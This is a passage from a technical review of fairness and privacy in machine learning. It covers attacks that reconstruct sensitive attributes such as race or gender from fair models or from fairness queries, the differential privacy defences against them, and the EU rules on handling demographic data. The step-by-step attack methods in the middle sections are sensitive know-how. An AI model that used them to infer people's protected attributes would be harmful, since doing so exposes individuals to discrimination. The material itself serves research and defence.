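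*AMULET* (Waheed, Duddu and Szyller, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, presents a software library for further tests that includes both adversarial debiasing and a reconstruction attack. It does not fill the gap, because the new interactions it tests involve other defences and its reconstruction attack recovers an average record for each class rather than any one person's. The newer attacks in *Do Fairness Interventions Come at the Cost of Privacy* infer membership and single attributes, not whole records.

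None of these studies tried to reconstruct training records from both a fair model and an unconstrained one trained on the same data. The claim that fairness constraints make reconstruction easier is therefore an inference from theory and from membership results such as Chang and Shokri's. The inference is weak because successful membership inference does not imply that reconstruction is possible. Balle and colleagues show that anyone who can reconstruct a record accurately can also tell which of two candidates was in the training data, but recognizing the right candidate is much easier than finding it among all possible records. They also found that noise too weak to rule out membership inference can still prevent accurate reconstruction.

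The reconstruction risk that has been measured comes from oversampling. Releasing the output of SMOTE, an oversampling method, can expose nearly every minority record, although the experiments that show this corrected an imbalance between labels rather than demographic groups.

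## What fairness requirements reveal about sensitive attributes

Most of the attacks described so far exploit what a model retains about particular people. A fairness requirement can also reveal information about sensitive attributes through group totals, even if no single record has much influence on the model. For example, an attacker who knows that a lender approves men and women at the same rate, and knows which applicants it approved, can rule out many combinations of who is a man and who is a woman.

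### Correcting a guess until the model looks fair

Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022), in *Exploiting Fairness to Enhance Sensitive Attributes Reconstruction*, turned this idea into an attack. The attacker starts with a guess at everyone's sensitive attribute and a confidence score for each guess, then changes the guesses as cheaply as possible until the model looks fair. If ŝᵢ is the first guess for person i (0 or 1), pᵢ the confidence and s*ᵢ the corrected guess, the attacker minimizes

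Σᵢ pᵢ |s*ᵢ − ŝᵢ|

while keeping each group's rate of positive predictions within the tolerance δ of the overall rate.

Suppose a lender approves four of eight applicants, with exact statistical parity between men and women. An attacker knows the decisions and guesses each applicant's gender.

| Applicant | Decision | First guess | Confidence | Corrected guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Approved | Man | 0.95 | Man |
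| 2 | Approved | Man | 0.80 | Man |
| 3 | Approved | Man | 0.55 | Woman |
| 4 | Approved | Woman | 0.70 | Woman |
| 5 | Refused | Man | 0.60 | Man |
| 6 | Refused | Woman | 0.65 | Man |
| 7 | Refused | Woman | 0.85 | Woman |
| 8 | Refused | Woman | 0.90 | Woman |

If the first guess were right, the lender would have approved three of the four men and one of the four women. Parity requires it to have approved half of each group. Changing one label can't achieve this, because groups of three and five can't be split in half. Changing two can, if both belong to the three approved "men" and three refused "women". The pair with the lowest total penalty is applicants 3 and 6, at 1.20. The attacker is less sure about applicant 5 than about applicant 6, but applicant 5 is a refused "man", and relabelling him as a woman would widen the gap in approval rates.

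The attack depends on good confidence scores. Because the true genders satisfy parity, at least two of those six guesses must be wrong. If exactly two are wrong and the attacker picks a pair at random, the correction fixes 0.67 errors on average and adds 1.33 new ones.

With thousands of people, the attacker can't try every combination. But only four kinds of change affect statistical parity: from man to woman or from woman to man, among the approved or among the refused. Within each kind, the attacker always does best by changing the least confident guesses first, so the only choice left is how many guesses of each kind to change. In the experiments, this took less than a second on average. For equal opportunity, the attacker applies the same method only to people with a positive label. For equalized odds, the attacker applies it to each label in turn.

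### Results on census data

Ferry and colleagues used three datasets of American census records, each with a different hidden attribute. In Adult, the attribute was gender. The other two datasets cover Texas in 2018. In ACSPublicCoverage, which has 98,928 people on low incomes, the attribute was whether a person belonged to the youngest quarter. In ACSIncome, which has 135,924 workers, it was whether a person was white.

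The researchers split each dataset into equal thirds for training, testing and the attacker, who knew the sensitive attribute of everyone in the last third. The attacker trained a random forest on that third to make the first guesses. The target models were decision trees with a maximum depth of 8, which the researchers made fair with either the reductions method or group-specific decision thresholds. They repeated each experiment 100 times. For models with group-specific thresholds, the table shows the share of people in the training data whose attribute the attacker guessed correctly before and after the correction.

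| Fairness definition | Adult (gender) | ACSPublicCoverage (age) | ACSIncome (race) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | 0.814 → 0.858 | 0.860 → 0.875 | 0.715 → 0.764 |
| Equal false positive rates | 0.807 → 0.844 | 0.860 → 0.870 | 0.688 → 0.735 |
| Equal opportunity | 0.805 → 0.807 | 0.859 → 0.861 | 0.685 → 0.689 |
| Equalized odds | 0.807 → 0.840 | 0.860 → 0.861 | 0.688 → 0.735 |

On ACSIncome, statistical parity let the attacker guess correctly for about 2,200 more people out of some 45,000. Equal opportunity helped the attacker little because people with a positive label are a minority in these datasets. With the reductions method, the attacker's accuracy rose by up to 0.06, with smaller gains at looser tolerances.

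The models were almost as fair on new records as on their training records. Under statistical parity on ACSIncome, the fairness gap was 0.002 on training records and 0.005 on test records. The correction should therefore work about as well on people outside the training data, so it doesn't depend on memorization.

### What the attacker has to know

For every person in the training data, the attacker needs the true label, the model's prediction and all attributes except the sensitive one. The attacker also needs similar records for thousands of other people, with the sensitive attribute included. A business partner who received a lender's training data without the race column might have all this, but someone who can only query the lender's website rarely would.

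Hiding the fairness constraint offers little protection. In experiments by Ferry and colleagues, the attacker used its own data to measure the model's fairness gap under several definitions, then assumed that the developer had used the definition with the smallest gap. For statistical parity on ACSIncome, the attacker identified the right definition in 80% of runs and achieved an accuracy of 0.754, compared with 0.764 when it knew the constraint.

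Guessing the wrong constraint can even help the attacker. When the Adult models satisfied equal opportunity, the attacker usually assumed equal false positive rates. That assumption happened to be roughly true and involved many more people, so accuracy reached 0.828 instead of 0.807. The small gains under equal opportunity in the table therefore don't show that this definition is safe.

### Whether fairness itself helps the attacker

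Ferry and colleagues argue that any improvement must come from the fairness constraint, because their attacker already used all the other information to make the first guess. But that guess may not have been the best available. They trained the random forest to give both groups equal weight, which tends to lower the overall share of correct guesses, yet they measured success by that share.

Enforcing parity can worsen the guesses of an attacker who has accurate probabilities. Suppose a lender approves 100 of 200 applicants, and the attacker knows how likely each applicant is to be a man.

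| Applicants | Chance of being a man | Best guess | Expected correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 approved | 90% | Man | 45 |
| 50 approved | 30% | Woman | 35 |
| 100 refused | 60% | Man | 60 |

About 60 of the 100 approved applicants and about 60 of the 100 refused applicants are men, so the lender satisfies parity. The best guesses of applicants' sex are right 70% of the time, but they make the lender look very unfair, because it approved all 50 applicants guessed to be women and only 50 of the 150 guessed to be men. The correction that loses the least accuracy relabels 50 refused applicants as women, which lowers accuracy to 65%.

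In a large dataset, a well-informed attacker learns almost nothing about any one person from knowing that a model is fair. At least part of the measured gain probably came from correcting a biased first guess. Researchers could check this by repeating the attack with a random forest trained only for accuracy and comparing the results with a baseline that guesses the larger group for everyone.

### Whether differential privacy would stop the attack

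Ferry and colleagues argue, without testing it, that differential privacy can't stop the correction because it limits how much a result depends on any one record, while their attack uses only group statistics. They are right that differential privacy does not prevent attackers from learning general patterns, such as which jobs are more common among women, and applying them to individuals. If the correction mostly fixes errors in the attacker's estimates of such patterns, training with differential privacy would leave most of the gain in place. But the attack would then reveal little that depends on a person's own record being in the data.

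They also point out that a guarantee of exact fairness is incompatible with differential privacy. In the example of the eight applicants, an attacker who knows seven of the genders can work out the eighth, because only one answer gives exact parity. Changing that one person's gender in the dataset would make the statement "this model is exactly fair" false, so guaranteeing the statement can't satisfy differential privacy for any finite ε.

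A lender that trains its model privately and then announces exact parity therefore breaks the privacy guarantee by making the announcement. The guarantee would hold if differential privacy covered everything the lender releases, including its fairness figures. In that case, with ε = 0.1, even an attacker who knew the genders of the other seven people, and had no other clue about the eighth, would be right at most 52.5% of the time.

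### Questions to a compliance team

Deducing one person's attribute from exact fairness figures is much more practical for someone who can request them repeatedly. *Can Querying for Bias Leak Protected Attributes?* (Hamman, Chen and Dutta, 2022) considers lenders whose developers are not allowed to see race or gender. A separate compliance team holds these attributes. The developers send the team their models' decisions on a test set, and the team replies with each model's fairness gap.

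The gap is the advantaged group's approval rate minus the disadvantaged group's, where the groups have N₁ and N₀ people. A developer who wants to know one person's race submits a model that approves only that person. The reported gap is 1/N₁ if the person belongs to the advantaged group and −1/N₀ if not. With 900 white and 100 Black people, that is +0.0011 or −0.01, so the developer can tell the person's race from the sign alone.

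A model that approves only one person would look suspicious, so the developer can instead submit a normal model, then a copy that also approves one person the first refused. The gap changes by the same +0.0011 or −0.01. The two models are almost equally accurate, so the compliance team may not notice anything odd.

To learn everyone's attribute, the developer treats each answer as a linear equation. If hᵢ(xⱼ) is model i's output for person j, the answer for model i is

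gapᵢ = Σⱼ hᵢ(xⱼ) vⱼ, where vⱼ is 1/N₁ for the advantaged group and −1/N₀ for the disadvantaged group.

With n people, querying n sufficiently different models is enough to solve for every vⱼ with ordinary algebra. Hamman and colleagues show that far fewer queries are enough when one group is small.

1. The developer first submits a model that approves one person, which reveals N₀ and N₁.
2. From each later answer, the developer subtracts the value it would have if everyone belonged to the larger group. What remains depends only on members of the smaller group.
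3. Many solutions fit the remaining equations. The developer picks the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, which tends to set most entries to zero. If the models' outputs vary randomly enough, the entries that are not zero mark the smaller group.

This technique, called compressed sensing, needs a number of queries roughly proportional to N_k log(n/N_k), where n is the number of people in the test set and N_k is the size of the smallest group. For 1,000 people with 100 in the smallest group, that is about 230 times a constant, using the natural logarithm. The developer needs fewer queries to learn the race of everyone in the test set when the smallest group is smaller.

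Hamman and colleagues tried this on the Adult dataset, using only the records of white and Black people, 10.4% of whom were Black. They created the extra models by adding small random changes to one model's scores. With a test set of 100 people, they identified race with 63% balanced accuracy after 25 queries and identified everyone's race correctly after 40. The 40 models averaged 86% accuracy, so a developer could plausibly present them as ordinary candidates. With 1,000 people, they reached 79% balanced accuracy after 300 queries and identified everyone's race correctly after 400.

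Even if only the size of the gap is reported, not its sign, the developer can still sort people into two groups, and knowing one person's race then identifies both groups. Queries about equal opportunity reveal nothing about people with a negative label. The leak comes from measuring fairness exactly, so none of these attacks depends on whether the submitted models are fair.

### Adding noise to the answers

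Hamman and colleagues propose that the compliance team add random noise to its answers, using a definition of differential privacy that protects each person's sensitive attribute. Deciding how much noise to add is difficult because one person's effect on the gap depends on the group sizes. Changing one person's race can move the gap by about 0.5 if the smaller group has only two people, but by only about 0.011 with groups of 900 and 100. The standard method, the Laplace mechanism, adds enough noise for the worst case, the two-person group.

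Tailoring the noise to the actual dataset could itself reveal something about that dataset. Their method, Attribute-Conceal, therefore also allows for other possible datasets but gives less weight to those that differ more from the real one. For m queries, and with N₀ as the smaller group, it calculates

Δ = max( m/(N₁ + 1) + m/N₀, e^(−ε(N₀ − 2)/(6m)) · (m/(n − 1) + m/2) )

and adds 6Δ/ε times a random draw from a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very long tails. For a single query about the 900 and 100 people with ε = 1, the formula gives a median error of about 0.07, compared with 0.35 for the Laplace mechanism. The first might be accurate enough to spot a large gap, while the second is almost useless.

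More queries require much more noise. For 40 queries about the same people, the median error would be about 80, although the gap can never exceed 1. A compliance team that wants to give useful answers and a strong guarantee has to limit the number of queries.

The errors in the experiments are much smaller than these formulas imply. For 40 queries about 100 people with ε = 100, Hamman and colleagues report an average error of 0.0007 for their method and 0.028 for the Laplace mechanism, but their formulas give median errors of about 0.27 and 0.14, respectively. The experiments may therefore have added less noise than the guarantee requires, and they don't show which method is better when developers send many queries.

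### When fair decisions hide the attribute

Fairness can also protect a sensitive attribute. *On the Alignment of Group Fairness with Attribute Privacy* (Aalmoes, Duddu and Boutet, 2022) studies an attacker who sees only the model's output for a person. The attacker has learned from other people's records how outputs differ between groups.

If the output is a yes-or-no decision, the best the attacker can do is to associate approval with one group and refusal with the other. Guessing that approved people are men and refused people are women has a balanced accuracy of

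½ (Pr[approved | man] + Pr[refused | woman]) = ½ (1 + Pr[approved | man] − Pr[approved | woman]).

An attacker who sees only the decision can guess which of two groups a person belongs to with an accuracy, averaged equally over the groups, of at most ½(1 + the statistical parity gap). For the COMPAS scores in Broward County, where the gap between Black and white defendants was 0.24, the limit is 0.62. Under exact statistical parity it is 0.5, so the decision reveals nothing about the person's group.

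The experimental results matched the formula. Aalmoes and colleagues trained small neural networks on four datasets, including Adult and COMPAS. On Adult, without a fairness constraint, an attacker who saw only the model's decisions inferred race with a balanced accuracy of 0.56 and sex with 0.58. When they enforced statistical parity with the reductions method, the attack did about as well as guessing. The constraint also reduced the model's accuracy by 15% on Adult and 5% on MEPS, a survey of medical care.

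A model's scores reveal more about sensitive attributes than its decisions do. On Adult, an attacker who saw the unconstrained model's scores reached 0.61 for race and 0.68 for sex. Equal approval rates are not enough to prevent this. For example, a model that gives men scores of 0.9 or 0.1 and women scores of 0.6 or 0.4 can approve half of each group, even though every score reveals the person's sex. The scores hide sex completely only if they have the same distribution for men and women. Adversarial debiasing aims for this, and it brought the attack close to chance.

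Equalized odds does not give the same protection, because it permits a perfect predictor, whose gap of 0.12 in Broward County would let an attacker reach 0.56. It does ensure that the decision gives no further information to an attacker who knows only the true outcome.

Ferry and colleagues' attacker has everyone's other attributes, labels and predictions, which explains the contrast with Aalmoes and colleagues' results more than the attacker's knowledge of the fairness constraint does. Aalmoes and colleagues partly attribute the contrast to that knowledge, since companies seldom reveal how they made a model fair, but Ferry and colleagues' attack worked nearly as well with an estimated constraint. Statistical parity protects an applicant from someone who sees only a yes-or-no decision, but not from a partner who holds the applicant's full file and can infer gender from occupation or marital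 status.

The protection also depends on the attacker seeing only the fair version of the model. In Tian and colleagues' experiments on faces, an attacker with scores from both before and after the correction correctly inferred gender far more often.

### The cost of holding demographic data

Most fairness interventions need to know who belongs to which group, and collecting that information creates risks before anyone trains a model. *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* (Andrus and Villeneuve, 2022) describes three ways to obtain it. Asking people probably gives the most accurate answers, but many decline. Paying others to label them gives more complete data but more errors. Companies often infer race from surnames and postal codes. This is cheap but can be inaccurate, and people may never learn that a company has classified them.

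They list three risks to individuals:

- **Privacy.** Others can use the data to discriminate, and governments can use information about someone's background to detain or deport them. Removing names doesn't always prevent someone from identifying the person again.
- **Misclassification.** A form may not offer a category that fits. Someone's own description of their race may also differ from how others see them, so an audit based on the form could miss discrimination based on appearance.
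- **Use beyond consent.** The American government built a tool called PATTERN in 2019 to assess prisoners' risk of reoffending. In March 2020 it told the Bureau of Prisons to use the tool to help choose whom to move to home confinement during the pandemic.

Whole communities face risks too. Collecting data in the name of fairness can expand surveillance of groups that governments and companies already watch closely. After users of the dating app Grindr learned that it had shared their HIV status with analytics firms, far fewer disclosed it. Broad categories such as "Asian American and Pacific Islander" can also misrepresent people by hiding disadvantaged groups within them. Communities may also lose their say over what counts as unfair treatment if the organizations that hold the data decide for them.

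Andrus and Villeneuve do not rule out collecting such data. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many American states and localities failed to record patients' race, which obscured how vulnerable Black, Indigenous and Latino communities were. Andrus and Villeneuve suggest that collection should start from the needs of the communities concerned, and that small samples or interviews can sometimes reveal a disparity without a large database.

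### European rules on sensitive data

European data protection law sets strict conditions for using "special categories" of personal data, such as ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not on this list, although ordinary data protection rules cover them. The strict conditions can prevent a company from checking whether its model discriminates by race. Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act of 2024 created an exception that allowed providers of high-risk AI systems to use such data, in exceptional cases, to detect and correct bias.

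On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending this rule, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Legal basis for processing special categories of personal data for bias detection*. The proposal is meant to extend the permission to providers of all AI systems and models and to deployers, the organizations that use them, according to a Council of the European Union document. The EU's data protection authorities responded in January 2026 by recommending that such processing be allowed only where strictly necessary, within clear limits and with strong safeguards, the National Law Review reports.

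The final law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), deletes Article 10(5) and replaces it with a new Article 4a. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. The new article extends the permission as the Commission wanted, but only where the processing is strictly necessary. For deployers and for providers of systems that are not high-risk, the bias must also be likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to illegal discrimination. Everyone who relies on the article must meet six conditions:

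1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not do the job.
2. Technical measures limit reuse of the data and protect it with state-of-the-art security and privacy methods, including pseudonymization (replacing names with codes).
3. Only authorized people bound by confidentiality have access, and the organization controls and documents that access.
4. No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
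5. The organization deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
6. Its records explain why it needed sensitive data and why other data would not have been enough.

The permission now applies to many more organizations, but the new article does not require the additional ones to look for bias. Providers of high-risk systems will have that duty once the high-risk rules apply. According to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, this will be from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

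Article 4a mainly protects the stored data and does not cover what fairness figures can reveal. Pseudonymization would not stop the developer in Hamman and colleagues' example, who already knows which record belongs to whom and needs only the answers to the queries. A regulator could treat those answers as unauthorized access to the data, or could count adding noise among the required privacy methods, but the article is unclear on both points. Deleting the race column would not stop the attack by Ferry and colleagues either, because it uses only the model's predictions, the other columns and the attacker's own data. Deletion does protect people if someone later breaks into the company's database, but the company has to collect the data again if the bias returns.

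## Differential privacy and its cost to small subgroups

Differentially private training limits how much a model can depend on any one person's data, whatever fairness intervention the developer uses. It also makes the model less accurate, and several studies have found that small subgroups lose the most accuracy.

### How private training works

Ordinary neural network training repeatedly picks a random batch of records, averages their gradients and adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the loss. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, changed this procedure to limit each record's effect. Their method, differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), repeats five steps.

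1. Pick a random batch in which each training record has the same small chance of appearing.
2. Calculate the gradient gᵢ of the loss separately for every record in the batch.
3. Clip each gradient to a maximum length C, by replacing gᵢ with gᵢ × min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖). This shortens long gradients without changing their direction and leaves short ones alone.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, add normally distributed noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate, and divide by the batch size.
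5. Move the parameters a small step in the direction opposite to the result.

*How to DP-fy ML* (2023) explains that clipping has to come before averaging because it must limit each record's contribution separately. One record can then change the sum by at most C, so the noise needed to hide it is proportional to C. Every training step leaks a little information, and an accounting method adds up the total. For 10,000 steps with batches of 1% of the data, σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, Abadi and colleagues' method gives an ε of about 1.26, compared with 9.34 from the best earlier method.

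### Why clipping works against reweighting

Reweighting multiplies a record's gradient gᵢ by a weight w, and clipping then limits the result to a length of at most C, so the record's contribution to the sum has length min(w‖gᵢ‖, C). If the lender that gives a weight of 5.8 to women who repaid sets C to 1, each of those women's records makes a contribution of length min(5.8‖gᵢ‖, 1).

| Length of gradient | After weighting | After clipping | Gain over clipping without the weight |
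|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 5.8 times |
| 0.6 | 3.48 | 1 | 1.7 times |
| 2.0 | 11.6 | 1 | None |

The weight has its full effect only for women whom the model already fits well. Women it misclassifies badly have the longest gradients, and clipping removes all the extra influence the weight would give them, so the model doesn't fit them any better. Reweighting can still help a little by giving the majority weights below 1, which shrinks gradients that were under the clipping limit, C. The developer could also raise C, but the noise would rise in proportion.

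Researchers have disagreed about whether weights are compatible with DP-SGD. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, state that the method's limits do not hold for oversampled or overweighted records. Rosenblatt and colleagues prove that weighting the loss leaves the privacy guarantee unchanged. These conclusions differ because a weight w applied before clipping cannot push a record's contribution above the clipping bound C, whereas one applied afterwards can raise it to wC. The noise would then have to grow to match.

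The proof assumes that the weights are fixed. It does not cover weights calculated from the number of records in each class, because changing one record then changes every record's weight slightly, and therefore many gradients at once. Calculating the weights from published population figures or noisy counts would avoid this problem.

### What ε guarantees

The definition of differential privacy directly implies a limit on the accuracy of any membership inference attack. Suppose the training data is either D, which contains a person's record, or D′, which lacks it. Let T be the probability that the attacker says "member" when the training data is D, and F the probability when it is D′.

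1. Applying the definition to the outputs that make the attacker say "member" gives T ≤ e^ε F + δ.
2. Applying it to the remaining outputs, with D and D′ swapped, gives 1 − F ≤ e^ε (1 − T) + δ.
3. The attack's balanced accuracy is A = (T + 1 − F)/2. Adding the two inequalities gives 2A ≤ e^ε (2 − 2A) + 2δ.
4. Solving for A gives

A ≤ (e^ε + δ)/(1 + e^ε).

The first two inequalities also limit the true positive rate at a low false positive rate. The table ignores δ, which is usually tiny.

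| ε | Highest possible balanced accuracy | Highest possible true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.27% |
| 3 | 0.953 | 2.0% |
| 5 | 0.993 | 14.8% |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 99.97% |

At ε = 1, an attacker can identify hardly anyone with confidence. At ε = 8, a common setting for neural networks, the guarantee permits an almost perfect attack. Real attacks on such models usually do far worse, partly because the guarantee assumes a very strong attacker, which Abadi and colleagues describe as one who has the model's parameters and controls all the other training records. A measured risk of 0.5 at ε = 8 therefore shows only that one attack failed, and a better one might succeed without breaking the guarantee.

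### Exact fairness and pure differential privacy

Differential privacy is called pure when δ is zero. *On the compatibility of privacy and fairness* (Cummings, Kimpara and colleagues, 2019) showed that pure differential privacy can rule out exactly equal error rates between groups, even for an algorithm that knows the whole population. The theorem is often cited as the stronger claim that no purely private algorithm can both satisfy exact equal opportunity and be more accurate than a model that gives everyone the same answer.

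In *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Privacy in Machine Learning*, Sushant Agarwal found an error in the proof. The proof relies on an example in which two groups are supposed to have different true positive rates, but both rates are actually 1. He proved a more general theorem by a different method.

1. Suppose the algorithm has some chance, however small, of producing classifier h from dataset D.
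2. If h were impossible on a dataset D′ that differs in one record, pure differential privacy would require Pr[h | D] ≤ e^ε × 0 = 0. This contradicts step 1, so h must be possible on D′ too.
3. Changing one record at a time can turn D into any other dataset of the same size, so h is possible on all of them.
4. If the algorithm guarantees fairness without exception, h must therefore be fair on every dataset.
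5. Suppose h refuses women with features x₁ and approves men with features x₂. Consider a dataset in which all women have features x₁, all men have features x₂, and some of each repaid. There, h refuses every woman who repaid and approves every man who did.
6. The same construction works for any classifier that does not treat everyone alike, so h has to approve everyone or refuse everyone.

The theorem still holds if a small fairness gap is allowed, because the gap in step 5 is as large as it can be. It no longer holds under two other relaxations. The first requires fairness only with high probability. The algorithm can then keep a tiny chance of producing an unfair classifier, so step 4 no longer follows. Cummings and colleagues describe an efficient private algorithm of this kind. The second relaxation lets δ exceed zero. A classifier with a probability of up to δ on one dataset can then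 be impossible on the next, so step 2 fails. *Differentially Private Fair Learning* (Jagielski, Kearns and colleagues, 2018) presents two algorithms for equalized odds with this weaker form of privacy. DP-SGD also has a δ above zero, so the theorem does not explain why it reduces accuracy more for some groups than for others.

Requiring exact fairness can make a model useless even without privacy protection. *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints* (Pinzón, Palamidessi and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two groups and one yes-or-no feature.

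| Group | Feature | Share of population | Chance of a positive label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | 37.5% | 45% |
| A | Yes | 12.5% | 75% |
| B | No | 25% | 75% |
| B | Yes | 25% | 80% |

If a positive label means repaying a loan, a lender that approves everyone is right 65% of the time. Refusing the people in the first row raises this to 68.75%, but the lender then approves only 36% of the people in group A who would repay and all of those in group B. To restore equal opportunity, it would have to refuse so many good borrowers in group B that approving everyone would be more accurate. This can happen only when the features do not fully determine the label, as is normal in lending or criminal justice.

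### Why small groups lose more accuracy

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained networks to recognize handwritten digits after reducing the number of 8s from 5,851 to 500. Ordinary training reached 97% accuracy on 8s and 99% on 2s. With DP-SGD at ε = 6.23, accuracy was 98% on 2s but 77% on 8s. Clipping without noise gave 93% on 8s, and so did noise without clipping, so most of the drop in accuracy came from combining the two.

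A typical batch of 256 images contained two or three 8s and about 28 of each other digit. With a clipping limit of 1, the 8s could together move the parameters by about 2.3 in any one direction, while each other digit could move them by about 28. The added noise had a standard deviation of 0.8. After 60 passes through the data, the average gradient for the 8s was still about ten times as long as for the well-represented digits, so the network was far from having learned the 8s. Larger batches narrowed the gap but increased ε.

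The same pattern appeared in more realistic tasks. With differential privacy, a network that classified faces by gender, trained on 29,500 lighter-skinned and 500 darker-skinned faces, lost more accuracy on the darker-skinned ones. Another, trained to detect the sentiment of 60,000 tweets in standard American English and 1,000 in African-American English, lost much more accuracy on the African-American English tweets. Subgroup size was not the only factor. In a set of nature photographs, the private network did well on reptiles even though they were fairly rare. A private language model was more accurate than the ordinary one for Reddit users with extremely small vocabularies, because their posts were easy to predict.

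The noise affects small groups strongly because, in an average, it grows faster than sampling error as the group shrinks. Rosenblatt and colleagues analyse a private classifier that estimates the mean of each class and puts the boundary halfway between. For values between −1 and 1, one person in a class of n can move its mean by up to 2/n, so the noise has to be proportional to 1/n, while ordinary sampling error is proportional to 1/√n. A class a quarter of the size therefore has twice the sampling error but four times the noise. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the noise in the mean has a standard deviation of about 0.04 for the lender's 480 men who repaid and 0.97 for the 20 women, so the estimate for the women would be close to meaningless.

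Strobel and Shokri's second reason is that small groups depend more on memorization, which private training suppresses. If 95% of models trained on a defendant's record predict his label correctly, and 15% of models trained without it do, his memorization is 0.80. Under the definition of differential privacy, at ε = 1, models trained on his record can be right at most e × 15%, or about 41%, of the time, so his memorization cannot exceed 0.26. If nothing else in the data helps to predict his label, the model will usually get him and similar people wrong. Sanyal, Hu and Yang (2022) reach a similar conclusion for long-tailed data in *How unfair is private learning?*, where they show that an algorithm cannot be private, accurate overall and accurate for minority subpopulations at once. They also show that accepting lower overall accuracy can produce good fairness under strict privacy.

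### A bound on the damage

Mangold, Perrot and colleagues (2022), in *Differential Privacy has Bounded Impact on Fairness in Classification*, give a more reassuring result. They use a model's margin on a record, which is its score for the true label minus its highest score for any other label. Adding noise to the parameters can change a prediction only if it moves the margin past zero. If moving the parameters by a distance d changes a record's margin ρ by at most L × d, the change in accuracy for any group is at most

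d × (average of L/|ρ| over the group).

For a model with p parameters and n training records, the distance between the private and ordinary models is roughly proportional to √p/n. Ten times as many records therefore reduce the possible change in fairness about tenfold. With enough data, neither model can be much fairer than the other.

This result is consistent with the experiments on digits and faces. The bound on d requires a strongly convex loss, as in logistic regression with a penalty on large coefficients, but the experiments used neural networks. A group that the model classifies with narrow margins has a large average of L/|ρ|, and small groups often have narrow margins. The bound only compares the private model with the ordinary one, so if the ordinary model serves a group badly, the private model can too.

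### Group-robust training

Hansen, Neerkaje and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Differential Privacy on Group Disparity Mitigation*, combined private training with group distributionally robust optimization, which minimizes the loss of the group whose loss is currently highest. They measured the gap in performance between the best and worst groups. On CelebA, where the task was to predict hair colour and the smallest group was blond men, the two kinds of training led to opposite results.

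| Training on CelebA | Overall accuracy, not private | Overall accuracy, ε = 0.99 | Gap, not private | Gap, ε = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.4% | 93.2% | 0.556 | 0.770 |
| Group-robust | 95.3% | 87.3% | 0.514 | 0.056 |

Group-robust training alone barely reduced the gap between groups, but adding differential privacy nearly closed it, though accuracy fell by eight points. Hansen and colleagues explain this by treating the privacy noise as a form of regularization. That fits earlier findings that fairness methods had little effect on large networks until something stopped the networks from fitting every training record.

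Differential privacy reduced the gap under group-robust training in four of the five datasets. In the fifth, which involved predicting stock volatility from recordings of company executives, the gap grew from 0.221 to 0.421. On American product reviews, the overall F1 score, a measure of accuracy, fell from 0.899 to 0.342, so the smaller gap there is of little value.

The privacy of these models is less certain than their fairness. Hansen and colleagues write that they clipped the gradient of each batch. If they meant this literally, they did not limit the gradients of individual records, and the stated values of ε would be wrong. However, they cite the standard method and may have described it loosely. They did not test the models' privacy with membership inference attacks.

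### Private models in the 2026 audit

Suleymanov and colleagues attacked differentially private random forests with ε from 1 to 50 and small DP-SGD networks with ε = 8, both with and without fairness interventions. Under their version of LiRA, the risk for the private forests was within 0.02 of 0.5 in 59 of 60 combinations of subgroup and method on the bank, COMPAS and MEPS data, but in only 14 of 20 on the synthetic data. Four of the six exceptions on the synthetic data involved minority negatives, the smallest subgroup.

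The low risk on real data came with very uneven changes in accuracy. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when private forests replaced ordinary ones in the set-up for Chang and Shokri's attack. An asterisk marks private forests with accuracy below 5%.

| Subgroup | No intervention | Reweighting | Reductions method |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS: non-white, no new arrest | +11.6 | +10.2 | +22.2 |
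| COMPAS: white, no new arrest | +9.5 | +11.8 | +21.7 |
| COMPAS: non-white, reoffended | −34.8 | −33.5 | −53.3* |
| COMPAS: white, reoffended | −28.1 | −31.8 | −45.5* |
| Bank: non-subscribers under 25 | +14.0 | +12.5 | +13.4 |
| Bank: non-subscribers aged 25 or over | +3.4 | +3.4 | +3.5 |
| Bank: subscribers under 25 | −55.5* | −51.9* | −54.6* |
| Bank: subscribers aged 25 or over | −42.6* | −42.9* | −43.1* |

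The private forests predicted that almost no bank customer would subscribe, whatever their age. With the reductions method, they also predicted that almost no defendant would reoffend. Such a model reveals little about its training data because it has learned little from the data. It can also look fair because it performs equally badly for both groups. Suleymanov and colleagues warn that many of the apparent fairness gains under differential privacy arise this way.

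In COMPAS, the accuracy loss depended on whether defendants reoffended rather than on subgroup size, because the private forests tended to predict the more common outcome for everyone. Non-white defendants who reoffended are one of the largest subgroups, yet they lost more accuracy than white defendants who reoffended, the smallest subgroup.

Private training made no difference on the law school data. The ordinary networks already recognized fewer than 5% of the students who failed, so their accuracy on that group could hardly fall further.

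In the audit, the smallest COMPAS subgroup, white defendants who reoffended, did poorly on both privacy and accuracy at intermediate values of ε. Their privacy risk stayed near 0.5 with only one of five methods (counting no intervention as one) at ε = 3 and with none at ε = 5, while their accuracy fell by 28 to 49 points. This subgroup is "privileged" and "favourable" under the paper's definitions, apparently because every positive label is coded as favourable, but "underrepresented" in its discussion.

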